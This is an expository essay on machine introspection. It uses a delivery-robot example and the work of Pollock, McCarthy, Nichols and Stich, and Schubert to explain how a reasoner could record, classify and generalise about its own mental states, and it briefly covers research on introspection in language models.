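# How an artificial reasoner could observe its own thoughts and generalise about them

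## What it means to observe and generalise about one's own thoughts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a means of learning about one's own mental states or processes while they are going on, or very shortly afterwards. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in humans, but anything that reasons could in principle examine its own reasoning. An engineer building such a system would have to decide how it notices that it has had a thought, and how it learns something general from many thoughts.

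Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around a town and plans each trip from its own estimates, such as how long a street will take or whether a gate is open. Some estimates come from a slow calculation over the map, and others are quick guesses from a single camera image, made when there is no time for anything better. The robot keeps arriving late, and to fix this, it has to find out which of its estimates it can trust.

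Suppose a delivery robot guesses that Mill Lane will take four minutes, but it takes six. For the robot to learn from the error, some part of it must register that it made the guess, which means detecting a mental state. If its planner overwrites each guess right after using it, the robot can't compare the guess with the actual time.

Then it has to classify the guess. Say that over a week the robot makes ten quick guesses, each two minutes short, and thirty slow calculations that are right on average. If it averages all forty errors together, it finds a shortfall of half a minute, which looks like noise. Sorting the estimates by how the robot made them makes it obvious that the quick guesses run short.

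Generalising is the step from those ten guesses to a conclusion that also covers the next one, such as "my quick guesses about travel times run about two minutes short". This is a self-generalisation, a conclusion about a whole class of one's own mental states, drawn by induction from observed instances. It can be wrong even if the robot detected and sorted its guesses perfectly. For example, all ten guesses might have been about hills, and the robot now adds two minutes to its guesses for flat streets as well.

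Only part of this is introspection in the strict sense, because philosophers generally limit the word to the present moment and the instants just before it. To use the Stanford entry's example, you may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but you can't know it by introspection alone; you have to remember it. The robot can likewise observe a guess while making it, but however well it observes its current thoughts, it can't draw a conclusion about its habits over forty guesses without a record of those guesses and how each trip turned out.

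Engineers have built something close to this robot. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents a path planner for robots that do jobs such as package delivery. The robot judges depth by comparing images from a pair of cameras. A better depth sensor, available only now and then, supplies the true distances for training, and a neural network learns which patches of a camera image go with errors. Another network uses those patches to estimate the probability that the robot will fail on a given stretch. The planner had over 80% fewer navigation failures than rival planners that also track their own competence. Many of those rivals count failures place by place, but a robot that learns its depth estimates fail on blank walls can use that knowledge in a new town, where a record of getting stuck outside the library would not help.

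Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, write an estimate as x̂ = x ⊕ δ, where x is the true value and δ is the error that combines with it. The error follows a probability distribution φ(z, y), where z stands for the sensor readings and y for any earlier estimates used in the new one. By learning φ, the robot learns how the likely error changes with what it is looking at, rather than just an overall error rate. It is unclear whether this counts as introspection, because the learned predictor works from raw sensor data and needs no information about how the perception algorithm operates inside. A second robot with the same images could run the same predictor about the first. The engineers also chose in advance which kind of state to track, so they did most of the classifying, although the robot does the generalising.

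### What counts as a mental state

A mental state, as the term is used here, is a belief, a desire, an experience or a step of reasoning, and it is defined by its role in thinking. The robot's belief that the footbridge is open is whatever state leads the planner to send parcels over the footbridge when they have to reach the far bank, and disappears when a barrier appears in the camera image. It doesn't matter which memory chip holds the state. In *What am I?*, the philosopher John Pollock (2007) compares mental states to the windows and files that a running word processor manipulates. Windows and files aren't made of anything non-physical, but we can say that a file is open without mentioning circuits.

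Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, use "mental states" just as broadly. Their term covers familiar beliefs, perceptions and moods, and also the variants and analogues of these that roboticists posit. None of this implies that the robot is conscious.

Introspective monitoring is a process inside a reasoner that registers the reasoner's own mental states and makes them available to its reasoning. A monitoring module is the part of the reasoner that does this. A fault counter that only the manufacturer can read registers something about a robot's states, but it doesn't count as introspective monitoring because the robot can't reason with that information.

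### Introspection and the other routes to self-knowledge

A reasoner can learn about itself without introspecting. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people learn many of their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as they learn other people's. You might know that you like Thai food because you've noticed yourself driving across town to get it. Similarly, the robot could look through its delivery log, see that it hasn't crossed the market square for a month, and infer, as anyone else with the log could, that it rates the square as risky.

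The reasoner could also learn about its own thinking from someone else. The dispatcher, for example, might tell it that it's too optimistic about hills. Such testimony can be wrong for reasons unrelated to introspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the example of a friend who is hiding her own anger and accuses you of being angry with her. Because she is normally reliable, you believe her, and so you form a false belief about your own mind without looking inward.

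Introspection would add privileged access, which is a way of learning about one's own states that an outside observer lacks, even with the same inputs and the same view of one's behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to rely on your face, your words or some physiological measurement. For the robot, the clearest case is a plan that it never carries out. Suppose it considers the canal path but takes the high street instead. A pedestrian following it would see no sign that it had considered the canal path, but a monitoring module could register that it had.

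Privileged access is hard to tell from inference, as a dispute about language models shows. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. This counts as introspection on their deliberately lightweight definition. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition leaves out privileged access, since anyone can read a sentence and guess how random it looks. When asked for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reported a low temperature, as would a reader judging by the style.

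Their own proposal requires introspection to yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same or fewer resources. The limit on resources matters because a technician who copied out the robot's whole memory and studied it for a week might also find the abandoned canal path, and that shouldn't count against the robot. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, likewise reserves the word for access to internal states and excludes a model that draws conclusions from its own transcripts. Kammerer and Frankish, by contrast, deliberately include self-interpretation, because a richer definition might carry over human peculiarities that other minds need not share.

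The dispute hardly matters for delivering parcels, because a true conclusion about hills is equally useful whether it comes from the log or from introspection. It starts to matter when a state does not affect behaviour, or when people want to rely on a system's account of itself because they cannot easily check it.

Privileged access is also not enough by itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of a network's activations (its internal numbers) passes a threshold. Even if the rule were perfectly reliable, its output would only correlate with the state, and the rule would not monitor the state as such. The same is true of a lamp on the robot that lights whenever the planner runs hot. The light correlates with difficult planning problems, but it gives the robot no record of what it was thinking, and so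 nothing to classify.

Psychologists use the broader term metacognition for both monitoring and controlling one's thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats introspection as the explicit part of monitoring, whose results a person, or a monkey given a suitable task, can express. A robot that gives its planner a few extra seconds whenever two routes come out nearly equal is exercising metacognitive control. A fixed rule could do this without producing anything the robot could report or learn from.

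### Beliefs about oneself, and reasons that give way

Suppose the fleet is told that Unit 14 underestimates hills. Our robot is Unit 14, but it has no record of its own number. It can believe the bulletin and allow extra time when it expects a parcel from Unit 14, yet still plan its own trips as before. It lacks a de se belief, a belief about oneself as oneself, of the kind people express with "I".

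In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) trace such beliefs to a mental "I" that picks out the thinker without describing it. They adapt a story by the philosopher John Perry about Rudolph Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford Library, who reads a complete biography of himself without realising that it is about him. Adding more facts to the book wouldn't help him realise this. On their account, an introspection module avoids this problem because its output is de se from the start, as in "*I* am trying to do such-and-such."

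Once the robot knows that the bad guesses are its own, it needs defeasible reasoning to discount them. Otherwise it could know that its guesses run short and still plan by them. A defeasible reason supports a conclusion, but further information can overturn it. Pollock gives an example in *Rational Cognition*. Jones, whom you trust, tells you that it is raining, so it is reasonable to believe that it is. Then Smith, whom you trust just as much, tells you that it isn't, and you should suspend judgement. Similarly, the robot's quick guess of four minutes is a defeasible reason to allow four minutes, and its self-generalisation that such guesses run short overturns that reason.

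Everything so far assumes that the robot's records are accurate, but they may contain confabulations, which are sincere but invented accounts of one's own mental states or reasons. For example, the robot might take the canal path only because it came first in a list of equally good options. When someone asks why, the component that produces its speech gives a plausible reason, "because it was shorter", and the robot stores this as fact. The choice is now in the wrong class, and any conclusion the robot draws about how it chooses routes will be based partly on that error.

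### Where the question comes from

Older philosophers worried less about such errors. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011), Descartes took knowledge of one's current thoughts to be infallible, and many others, including Locke, held similar views. Most philosophers have since given up the claim of infallibility. Locke's idea that the mind observes its own operations through an inner sense, much as it sees the world through the eyes, has lasted better. David Armstrong defended a version of it in the twentieth century. His best-known example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a truck driver who "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving, having steered competently the whole way with no introspective awareness of it. Critics doubt that thoughts are the kind of thing one could look at.

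Pollock reached the subject through engineering. *How to build a person* (Pollock, 1989) tells a fable about Oscar, a self-conscious machine, and Pollock later wrote a real reasoning program, OSCAR. He wanted both a general theory of rational cognition and an artificial agent that implements it, because he thought the only real test of such a theory was to run it on complex examples. The program uses defeasible reasoning because, as Pollock writes in *OSCAR*, a generally intelligent agent has to cope while ignorant of "most matters of fact". These include facts about its own thinking, and he argued that such an agent has to introspect.

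### What could count as evidence

Pollock makes a design argument, in which he starts from a task and works out what any agent would need to do it. Such an argument could establish that the robot needs a monitoring module, but not that any existing person or machine has an accurate one. A designer may also think something is necessary only because he hasn't imagined a way to do without it. The depth-error predictor, for example, can do a fair part of the job without representing thoughts as thoughts.

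Logical proofs can establish what no consistent reasoner could believe about all its own beliefs, however well it was built. But the reasoners in these proofs are idealised, and real ones may never get near the limit. Philosophical arguments about inner sense concern the more basic question of whether "observing a thought" describes anything coherent.

An experimenter can secretly control what influences a person's choice and then compare that cause with the person's explanation. Early psychologists instead used introspection as their instrument. They disagreed about whether thoughts without any sensory component exist, and the dispute ended in deadlock because each side had only its own introspective reports as evidence. Researchers now treat such reports as data, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they side with the best model from behaviour and the brain when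 a report conflicts with it. Such results show how well one evolved species observes its own thoughts, but a machine might do much better or worse.

Programs that monitor their own reasoning are easier to check, because the programmer can compare every state with the program's record of it. A working program proves that its mechanism is sufficient for the task, usually in a domain where the programmer chose the categories.

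Language models have no hand-written categories, and they have learned from human text how people talk about their minds, so a fluent self-description is weak evidence by itself. Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the description. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarises one method, which compares how well a model and an outside model predict the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Other researchers alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change, so they can check its report against a known answer.

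## Why a reasoner would need to monitor its own thoughts

Pollock's design argument for introspection is about agents that have to cope with more or less anything. Ismael and Pollock call its approach "the design stance". They look at the agent from outside, assume as little as possible about selves, and ask which parts the agent can't work without. Philosophers more usually take people's beliefs about themselves as data and look for a theory that fits them.

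Many machines work without introspection. A chess program has to represent the positions of the pieces and the effect of each move, but it doesn't have to find out whether it can physically move a piece. A designer who knows exactly where an agent will operate can build in the facts it needs. Ismael and Pollock call such an agent "brittle" because it stops working once the world differs from those facts. The design argument is therefore about agents that have to learn, and it depends on there being things they can't learn without observing their own states.

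### Oscar, and learning what hurts

Pollock's *How to Build a Person* contains a fable about machines of this kind. *The physical and mental bases of thought* (Banaji, 1992), a review of the book, describes the fable's species, the Oscarites, which readers soon recognise as their own. Oscarites have three layers of sensors. External sensors perceive the surroundings and register pain, introspective sensors detect what the external sensors are doing, and second-order sensors make the Oscarites aware of the sensors below.

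The review doesn't cover what a machine could learn from each layer, but the example of a hot stove makes it fairly clear. With external sensors alone, Oscar can see the stove, and a pain signal can make it pull its hand away. This protects the hand, but Oscar may well touch the stove again tomorrow, because nothing connects its beliefs about stoves with its reflex. Introspective sensors provide the connection by letting Oscar reason about "my hand hurts". It can then notice that this tends to follow "I touched the stove", and generalise. According to Pollock's *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem* (2005), this is why people introspect pain. They can learn when it tends to occur and avoid those circumstances, and they introspect pleasant feelings so that they can seek them out.

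Oscar could use the same layer to learn when its eyesight is unreliable. If it only formed beliefs about the road, it would take a mirage for a puddle that keeps vanishing. By also registering "I'm having a visual impression of water", it could discover that such impressions are often wrong on hot days.

According to Banaji, awareness of the lower sensors allows an intelligent machine to "invent" a mind/body problem. Oscar can feel a pain, and with the right instruments it could also look at the circuit where the pain occurs. Pollock compares this to feeling a ball and seeing it. Nobody concludes that there are two balls, because people use sight and touch together all the time, but they hardly ever see inside their own heads. Pollock thinks that if our heads were transparent and we could watch the events in them, we would find it commonplace that our inner senses were detecting those same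 events.

Banaji also reports that Pollock considered awareness at several levels both necessary and sufficient for artificial intelligence. The stove example doesn't support so strong a claim. A simple learning rule could weaken whichever action came just before a damage signal, and Oscar would come to avoid stoves without representing its pain as a state of itself. But it would lack a belief that it could combine with other beliefs. If someone tells Oscar that the grill gets as hot as the stove, it must already believe that touching hot things hurts to work out that the grill will hurt too. So pain is a much stronger reason to build in introspection if the agent plans by reasoning from general beliefs.

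### Learning what one can do

An agent also has to know which of its plans it can carry out. A designer could give a simple agent a list of its abilities, but a more sophisticated agent's skills and body change, so it has to keep learning what it can do. Ismael and Pollock argue that it learns this by induction, inferring that it will be able to do something again because it has often done it in similar circumstances. To do this, the agent has to distinguish between doing something and having it happen, such as moving its arm and having somebody knock it. They conclude that the agent needs machinery for introspecting what it is trying to do, and they find it hard to see an alternative. The machinery needn't be infallible, and the agent doesn't need a theory of what trying is.

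Suppose the delivery robot wants to know whether it can climb kerbs. In a month it tries to climb twenty and gets up eight of them. On four other occasions a passer-by lifts it onto the pavement. If the robot records only its movements, it will find twelve ascents and no failures, because a failed attempt looks like a moment spent standing next to a kerb. It needs a different figure:

P(climb | try) = successful tries / all tries = 8/20 = 40%

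The record of movements contains neither the eight nor the twenty. To get them, the robot has to know when it was trying.

The difference affects what the robot should do. Say a shortcut over a kerb saves five minutes if the robot climbs it and loses ten if it doesn't. A robot that believes it always succeeds will expect to gain five minutes. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, the shortcut loses four minutes on average (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4). Pollock's *Publications* (2013), an annotated list of his works, includes a paper that makes a related point, criticising classical decision theory for overlooking the fact that an agent may be unable to perform an action, or even to try.

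Introspection here could be as simple as keeping a log. An engineer would probably record the commands that the robot sends to its wheels. But the same command drives the robot along a flat street, so the log also has to include the goal, which makes it a record of what the robot was trying to do. If the robot can reason with that record, it is doing a very modest kind of introspective monitoring in the sense used here. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that part of doing something intentionally is knowing that you are doing it. Ismael and Pollock complain that she never explained how anyone could know this. A robot, at least, could know it from its log.

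They also imagine a robot spread around a room. Its cameras are fixed in the corners, its electronics sit in a box on the ceiling, and its hands ride around the floor on electric carts. It can't tell from the cameras alone which hands belong to it. If it can sense its own hand movements, it can compare them with what the cameras show and discover which hands it controls. It can then learn that backing those hands up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger", or need to recharge. It can see the socket and the carts through its cameras, but it needs introspection to detect its hunger, and without that it couldn't learn what the socket is good for.

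### Redirecting one's own reasoning

Pollock ties the need to introspect thoughts to what he calls reflexive cognition, which is thinking that reasons about its own course and redirects it. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a draft chapter, he divides thinking between step-by-step reasoning and what he calls quick and inflexible modules. When you catch a baseball, for example, a built-in process estimates its trajectory almost immediately, but only by assuming that nothing will get in the way. If the ball is about to bounce off a telephone pole, you have to wait and see where it goes next. Reasoning can in principle deal with any situation, but it is slow.

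Pollock therefore pictures a rational agent as a set of quick modules, plus reasoning that corrects their output where necessary. People accept what the modules produce unless they have a reason not to. They can introspect the belief a module produces but not how the module works, and they need at least that much access to correct that belief. The delivery robot, for example, can distrust its figure for Mill Lane only if it registers that figure as a quick guess.

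Pollock claims that reflexive cognition makes thinking more flexible and more efficient. Monitoring is extra work, but it lets an agent notice that it has spent a minute comparing two routes that differ by three seconds, and stop. He adds that people also introspect how much they like their situation and particular features of it, because these likings help them decide what to aim for.

None of this requires an agent to monitor everything. As Pollock points out in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, people rarely form beliefs about how things look to them. When they look around a room, they form beliefs about the furniture. They could attend to their visual impressions each time, but that would waste limited resources. He also thinks an agent could consist entirely of quick modules, and that many moderately sophisticated animals may be like this. Pollock gives introspection a "rather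 minor role" even in human self-knowledge. Most of what he believes about himself, such as that he was born in Kansas and rides a mountain bike, isn't about his mental life.

Even so, reflecting on their own thoughts may not help people think better. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012, on empirical grounds, that reflection is not reliable enough to have the value philosophers usually give it. Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that even if Kornblith's facts are right, they cover only individuals reflecting alone, not reflection as a social activity.

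A designer can partly avoid this dispute, because a robot's monitoring could be better than a person's. The dispute matters more for Pollock's argument from evolution. He says it would be surprising if the states we introspect played no role in cognition, and asks, "Why else would we have evolved to introspect them?" But evolution also produces traits with no function, such as male nipples, so the fact that humans introspect is only weak evidence that introspection is useful.

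### Why thoughts and not neurons

Even if Oscar's inner sensors detect events in its circuits, Pollock argues that they should report "I thought the gate was open" rather than a list of voltages. He extends his word-processor comparison, likening a mind to a virtual machine, which exists because a program is running. A machine table describes how the virtual machine works by listing which states lead to which others. Introspection adds feedback loops to that table. A thought leads to a belief about the thought, which can then change what the agent thinks next. For this to happen, introspection has to respond to the states in the table, which are mental states.

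To generalise about its thoughts, the robot also needs them described more abstractly than as voltages. Its ten quick guesses about hills might occupy ten different places in its memory, and a new processor might store them differently. If the monitoring module reported only voltages, the robot would have trouble seeing that the guesses had anything in common. It can learn from them only if the module describes them all as quick guesses.

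### Are the reports just a story?

All this assumes that there are mental states for introspection to report. According to Pollock, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks our beliefs about them are just a story we make up. If so, all introspection might be like the robot's invented reason for taking the canal path. Ismael and Pollock quote a passage in which Dennett calls people "virtuoso novelists" who try to make their rather disunified behaviour cohere into a good story with the self as its main character. They add that he elsewhere treats the self as real, though abstract, so it isn't clear how much he means to deny.

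Pollock replies that Dennett is wrong to model introspection as an inner eye. We can ask how well eyesight captures the world because the world exists whether or not anyone is looking, and Dennett asks the same question about introspection. For Pollock, introspection is a working part of the machine, and nobody can fully specify the machine's states without describing how introspection links them. He concludes that it is a tautology that there are states for introspection to report, just as it is a tautology that there are windows for the display on his monitor to represent. We can't find thoughts by looking into the head with a microscope, any more than we can find windows by searching inside a computer.

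This is a good argument that the states exist, but it works only if human thinking really is a virtual machine with introspection as one of its parts, and Pollock calls that a contingent hypothesis. He has some evidence for it. People who report that they can't see the apple on the table normally can't reach and pick it up, and people's choices fit the preferences they report.

It does much less to show that the reports are accurate. The progress bar that appears when you copy a file is as much a part of the running program as any window, but it can still show 90% ten minutes after the copying has stopped. Pollock concedes in a note that introspection isn't infallible, because a machine table describes only what normally happens. His example of an exception is a stray cosmic ray that makes a word processor display an "x" when he types a "w". But that is a malfunction, and Dennett's novelist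 isn't malfunctioning. A machine that *normally* invents reasons for its choices also has a machine table, which links each choice to an invented reason, and Pollock's tautology is just as true of that machine.

Pollock even gives an example of a report going wrong in this way. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, he notes that most people think shadows on snow are grey, although landscape painters discover early on that they are blue. Someone asked how a particular shadow looks to him may answer "grey" without paying serious attention to it. He has a visual experience that he could report, but his answer comes from his general belief about shadows. The answer is made up in much the way Dennett describes, but this is only an occasional lapse, so it doesn't show that Dennett is right about introspection as a whole.

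A better reason to expect introspection to be accurate is that an agent uses it to decide what to do. If the robot's record of its attempts were invented, its figure of 40% would be wrong and its plans would keep failing. A report that guides action is therefore useful only if it is roughly right. This reasoning doesn't apply to reports that are never tested. When a customer asks why the parcel came by the canal, a plausible but false answer does the robot no harm. We should therefore expect an agent to report its pains and attempts more accurately than its reasons, and experiments on people can test this.

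A reasoner may also fail to do what its design makes possible. *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), a critical notice of the book, objects to its assumption that people are "overwhelmingly rational". The notice points out that the theory doesn't need this assumption, because it describes people's competence, not how they perform. Similarly, a person could have all the machinery needed for introspection and still use it badly.

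### How the power to redirect thinking makes irrationality possible

In *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), Pollock argues that people can be irrational in their beliefs because they are reflexive, meaning they can influence their own reasoning. A robot without that ability draws whatever conclusion its rules require from each observation. It may have a bad map and be wrong about nearly everything, but it always follows its rules.

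Suppose the robot now decides which questions to pursue and when to stop. This morning it saw workmen at the footbridge, so it has a reason to doubt that the bridge is open. But checking would take a minute, and the robot has a strong built-in tendency to keep moving, so it decides not to check, disregards the workmen and goes on believing that the bridge is open. A bad decision about what to do has left it with an unjustified belief. This is why Pollock says that a theory of rational belief must include a theory of rational action.

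Pollock traces such bad decisions to a general difficulty in overriding built-in shortcut modules. In the abstract of a 2004 talk with the same title, he blamed conditioned likings instead. For example, someone who has come to hate opening bills might leave one unopened and go on believing there is money in the account. In both explanations, reasoning fails to overrule something it should.

Pollock's claim that *all* irrational belief has this source is harder to accept. A hope could presumably bias a quick module directly, so that the robot sees an open bridge because it wants one, without making any decision. Pollock can reply that this isn't irrational. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* he counts a process as rational or irrational only if the agent can introspect it, and nobody can introspect the inside of a module. The robot would be irrational only if it had reason to distrust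 the module and still didn't correct it. His defence of the claim would therefore rest partly on how he defines irrationality.

In the same chapter, he asks why humans can hold unjustified beliefs at all, and whether it would be better to design an agent that couldn't break its rules of reasoning, so that wishful thinking was impossible. He says he doesn't know. *Irrationality and cognition* suggests an answer. In it, he argues that most so-called rules of rationality only describe how people think by default, and that a reflexive thinker can be perfectly rational in breaking them. "Believe what the camera shows" is usually a good rule for the robot, but it should break the rule for blank walls if it has learned that its depth estimates fail on them. Making the rule unbreakable would prevent some wishful thinking, but it would also prevent the robot from using what it had learned about its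 mistakes.

Pollock adds that people who notice they have been irrational tend to want to correct it. The robot could have the same tendency, but it would help only with lapses the robot detects. If its memory falsely records that it checked the bridge, it won't see anything to correct.

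## What a monitoring module would have to do

The robot can correct only the mistakes that its monitoring has registered, so a designer has to decide what the module writes down. Suppose that at 9:14 the robot turns a corner, takes one camera image and forms the belief that the canal gate is open. At 9:20 it reaches the gate and finds it shut. To learn anything general from this, it needs a record of roughly this form:

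| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | the canal gate is open |
| Attitude | belief |
| Owner | me |
| Time | 9:14 |
| Source | quick guess from one camera image |
| Outcome | gate shut, 9:20 |

The simplest design for a monitoring module supplies only the first three lines.

### Copying a belief

The philosophers Nichols and Stich propose that design in *Reading One's Own Mind* as a theory of how people know their own beliefs. They picture the mind as having a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". Each box stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects, not a place in the brain. To believe that the gate is open is to have a representation with that content in the Belief Box. Their Monitoring Mechanism copies the representation, puts the copy into the blank in "I believe that ___" and places the result back in the Belief Box. It deals with desires and intentions in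 much the same way.

Many psychologists think instead that people work out their own mental states using the same theory of mind they apply to others. On the strictest version of that view, the robot would notice itself heading for the canal and infer that it believed the gate was open. But people can say what they are thinking while sitting still, when their behaviour gives them almost no evidence. Nichols and Stich also argue that if the theory of mind could use the contents of the boxes as well, it would be redundant for this purpose, because copying them would be enough. Only experiments can settle which account is true of people, but copying is clearly easier for a machine, because its designer can give the module access to the boxes.

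The mechanism can't report how the robot reached its belief, because it takes only the content as input. If a lock-keeper had radioed that the gate was open, the Belief Box would have held the same representation, and the mechanism would have produced the same sentence. To find the source, the robot would have to reason about what caused the belief. Nichols and Stich assign this reasoning to the theory of mind, which can get it wrong. They describe studies in which three-year-olds who had only been told what was in a drawer often said they had seen it.

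A designer could solve this by tagging each belief with its source, such as "quick guess" or "radio message". The mechanism could then simply copy the tag along with the content, but every belief-forming process in the robot would have to label what it produces. Without the tags, the robot can only reconstruct the source afterwards, which can easily introduce confabulations into the record.

### What the module can reach

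A program could read much more of itself than a person can. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, points out that a designer can make every part of a machine's memory readable to the program. He also doubts that self-observation needs a special mechanism. A robot might look up its own beliefs with the same operation it uses to look up a street.

This access is less useful for beliefs that come from Pollock's quick and inflexible modules, such as the robot's belief about the gate. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock describes human vision as a series of computations that leads to a visual image and then to a belief, and people can't introspect the early stages. If the robot works the same way, its record can include the module and the image, but not why the module's output was "open". With enough records, the robot could discover that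 these guesses often fail at dusk, but not that the module misclassifies the gate's shadow as a gap.

The designer could let the robot read the numbers inside the module, but they would be no easier to generalise about than voltages. The module would probably be slow if it had to represent its grounds as beliefs, one after another.

The limit may also apply to induction. Pollock thinks psychological evidence strongly suggests that quick modules do most of people's everyday inductive and probabilistic inference. If so, someone's impression that they are bad at judging distances may be the output of a quick module, and introspection won't reveal a list of past misjudgements behind it.

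Perceptions are hard to monitor for a different reason. Nichols and Stich doubt that copying works for them, because the experience of looking into a quarry may not be the sort of thing that can fill the blank in a sentence. They tentatively add a separate set of monitors that take in perceptions and produce beliefs such as "I see rocks", but they admit they have no idea how these would work in detail. The robot has a similar difficulty with its camera image. It can store the image, but something has to describe the image before the robot can draw conclusions from it.

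### When it makes a record

Nichols and Stich say that their mechanism does its copying "when activated", but they don't specify what activates it. It can't run all the time on everything in the Belief Box, because its output is also a belief. It would go from "I believe that the gate is open" to "I believe that I believe that the gate is open", and so on without end.

In people, a deliberate shift of attention can trigger self-observation, as in Pollock's example of looking around a room. For computers, McCarthy suggests a clock interrupt, a hardware signal that regularly pauses one program so that another can inspect it. He imagines a reasoning program that uses a theorem prover written by someone else. The program looks through the prover's intermediate results, and if too many are redundant, it restarts the prover and forbids sentences of a certain form. It needs only limited information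 about how the prover works. McCarthy expects self-awareness to be much more useful in programs that keep running than in those that compute an answer and stop.

The choice of trigger affects what the robot can learn. If it records a guess only when something goes wrong, its log will contain mostly wrong guesses, and it may conclude that quick guesses always fail. Recording at fixed intervals avoids this bias but could miss a guess that the planner uses and overwrites within half a second. The robot could instead record every belief the quick module produces, which is practical for a few guesses an hour but perhaps not for dozens a second.

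Knowing what its triggers are also helps the robot. McCarthy sees a use for beliefs such as "If X happens, I will be aware of Y". His example is a machine that knows it will notice if its battery runs low, so it can treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the battery is fine. If it finds out that the sensor is broken, it can no longer draw that conclusion.

### Labelling the thought

The robot could hope that the gate is open while believing that it is shut. A hope and a belief can have exactly the same content, so the module has to identify the attitude from something other than the content. In Nichols and Stich's design, it uses the box that holds the state. If the module mislabelled the hope as a belief, the robot would record an error every time the gate turned out to be shut. It would come to distrust its judgement of gates even though it had judged them correctly.

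McCarthy wants many more kinds of label. He recommends starting with too many distinctions and merging them later if they don't matter, so he keeps intentions separate from goals. He also wants robots to have lasting hopes and fears. A person's brain is always changing, but a particular hope can last for years, and the person can observe it repeatedly. A monitoring module can follow such a state much more easily than a passing pattern in the hardware.

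The module also has to add the time. "I believe that the gate is open" becomes false at 9:20, when the robot sees that the gate is shut. If the robot then deletes the sentence, as it should delete any belief it finds false, it loses the evidence of its mistake. "At 9:14 I believed that the gate was open" stays true, so the robot can keep it. Kammerer and Frankish observe that people can't introspect when they formed their standing beliefs, whereas a personal computer easily records when its files changed. So a machine could easily do better than people here.

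Nichols and Stich's template includes the owner, because it begins with "I". McCarthy shows that a machine can sometimes omit the owner. In his notation, Holds(Hungry, s) means that hunger is present in the mental situation s, and the agent needs the longer Hungry(I) only if it has to compare its hunger with someone else's. A robot's private log can also omit the owner, because every entry belongs to that robot. If the fleet pools its logs, each entry has to include its owner, and the robot has to know which owner is itself. McCarthy adds that the boundary of a computer system's self may be somewhat arbitrary, whereas people have a skin. If a server at the depot makes some guesses for the robot, the designer will have to decide whether to count them as the robot's own.

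### Storing the record and asking about it

*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) describes a robot that stores all its beliefs as sentences of logic. McCarthy calls one part of its memory "consciousness", meaning only that sentences have to be there before the robot can reason with them. New sentences push older ones into the main memory, from which the robot can retrieve them later.

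McCarthy wants a robot to observe its body and power supply, its goals and intentions, and what it can currently achieve. He also wants it to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs. It should observe how it arrived at its current beliefs, because it will have reached most of the important ones by defeasible reasoning and may have to revise them. If its camera lens turns out to be dirty, for example, the robot can look up which of its beliefs came from the camera. It should also be able to answer the question "Why don't I believe P?"

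The robot also has to recognise what it doesn't know. McCarthy (1995) writes in the abstract of *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory can't settle a question and that it must look elsewhere. This is harder than establishing that it knows something. The robot can show that it knows a phone number by finding or deriving it, but to show that it doesn't, it must prove that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. Contradictory beliefs imply everything in ordinary logic, so such a proof would also show that the beliefs are consistent, and Gödel's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own consistency. McCarthy gets around this by proving only that, if the beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them.

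Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, proposes a simpler solution in which the robot finds out whether it knows something by running its ordinary retrieval procedure, called ASK, on the question. If the answer is yes, it knows, and if the answer is no, it doesn't. ASK can do fairly complex work, such as figuring out that Copenhagen is north of Rome, but it isn't meant to test whether 4567 is prime. So the robot may correctly say that it doesn't know something that its beliefs imply. For most purposes this is the more useful answer. For example, a robot at a locked gate needs to know whether it can produce the code now.

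It also has to check that it has the right kind of answer. Suppose the robot correctly believes that the gate code is the caretaker's favourite number, but doesn't know what that number is. It still can't open the gate. Schubert, who uses a phone number as the example, therefore requires the robot to have the digits before it counts as knowing the number.

Schubert presents these ideas as variations on McCarthy's proposals and additions to them. McCarthy's list is mostly about what a robot should observe, while Schubert's definition of "explicit self-awareness" adds conditions on how the robot represents what it observes. The self-knowledge must be in a form that is easy to examine. The robot must be able to express it, preferably in ordinary language, and to reason with it as it does with everything else it knows. An operating system that monitors its own processes doesn't qualify, because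 it has no general reasoning to connect its observations to.

The last condition matters when the robot interprets a gap in its records. Schubert imagines a household robot whose owner asks whether anyone phoned. It shouldn't say no just because it can't find a record of a call, since it might have been out of earshot. It should check that it was switched on and near the phone, and that it normally remembers calls for several days. To do this, it has to combine its journal with general beliefs about its own hearing and memory.

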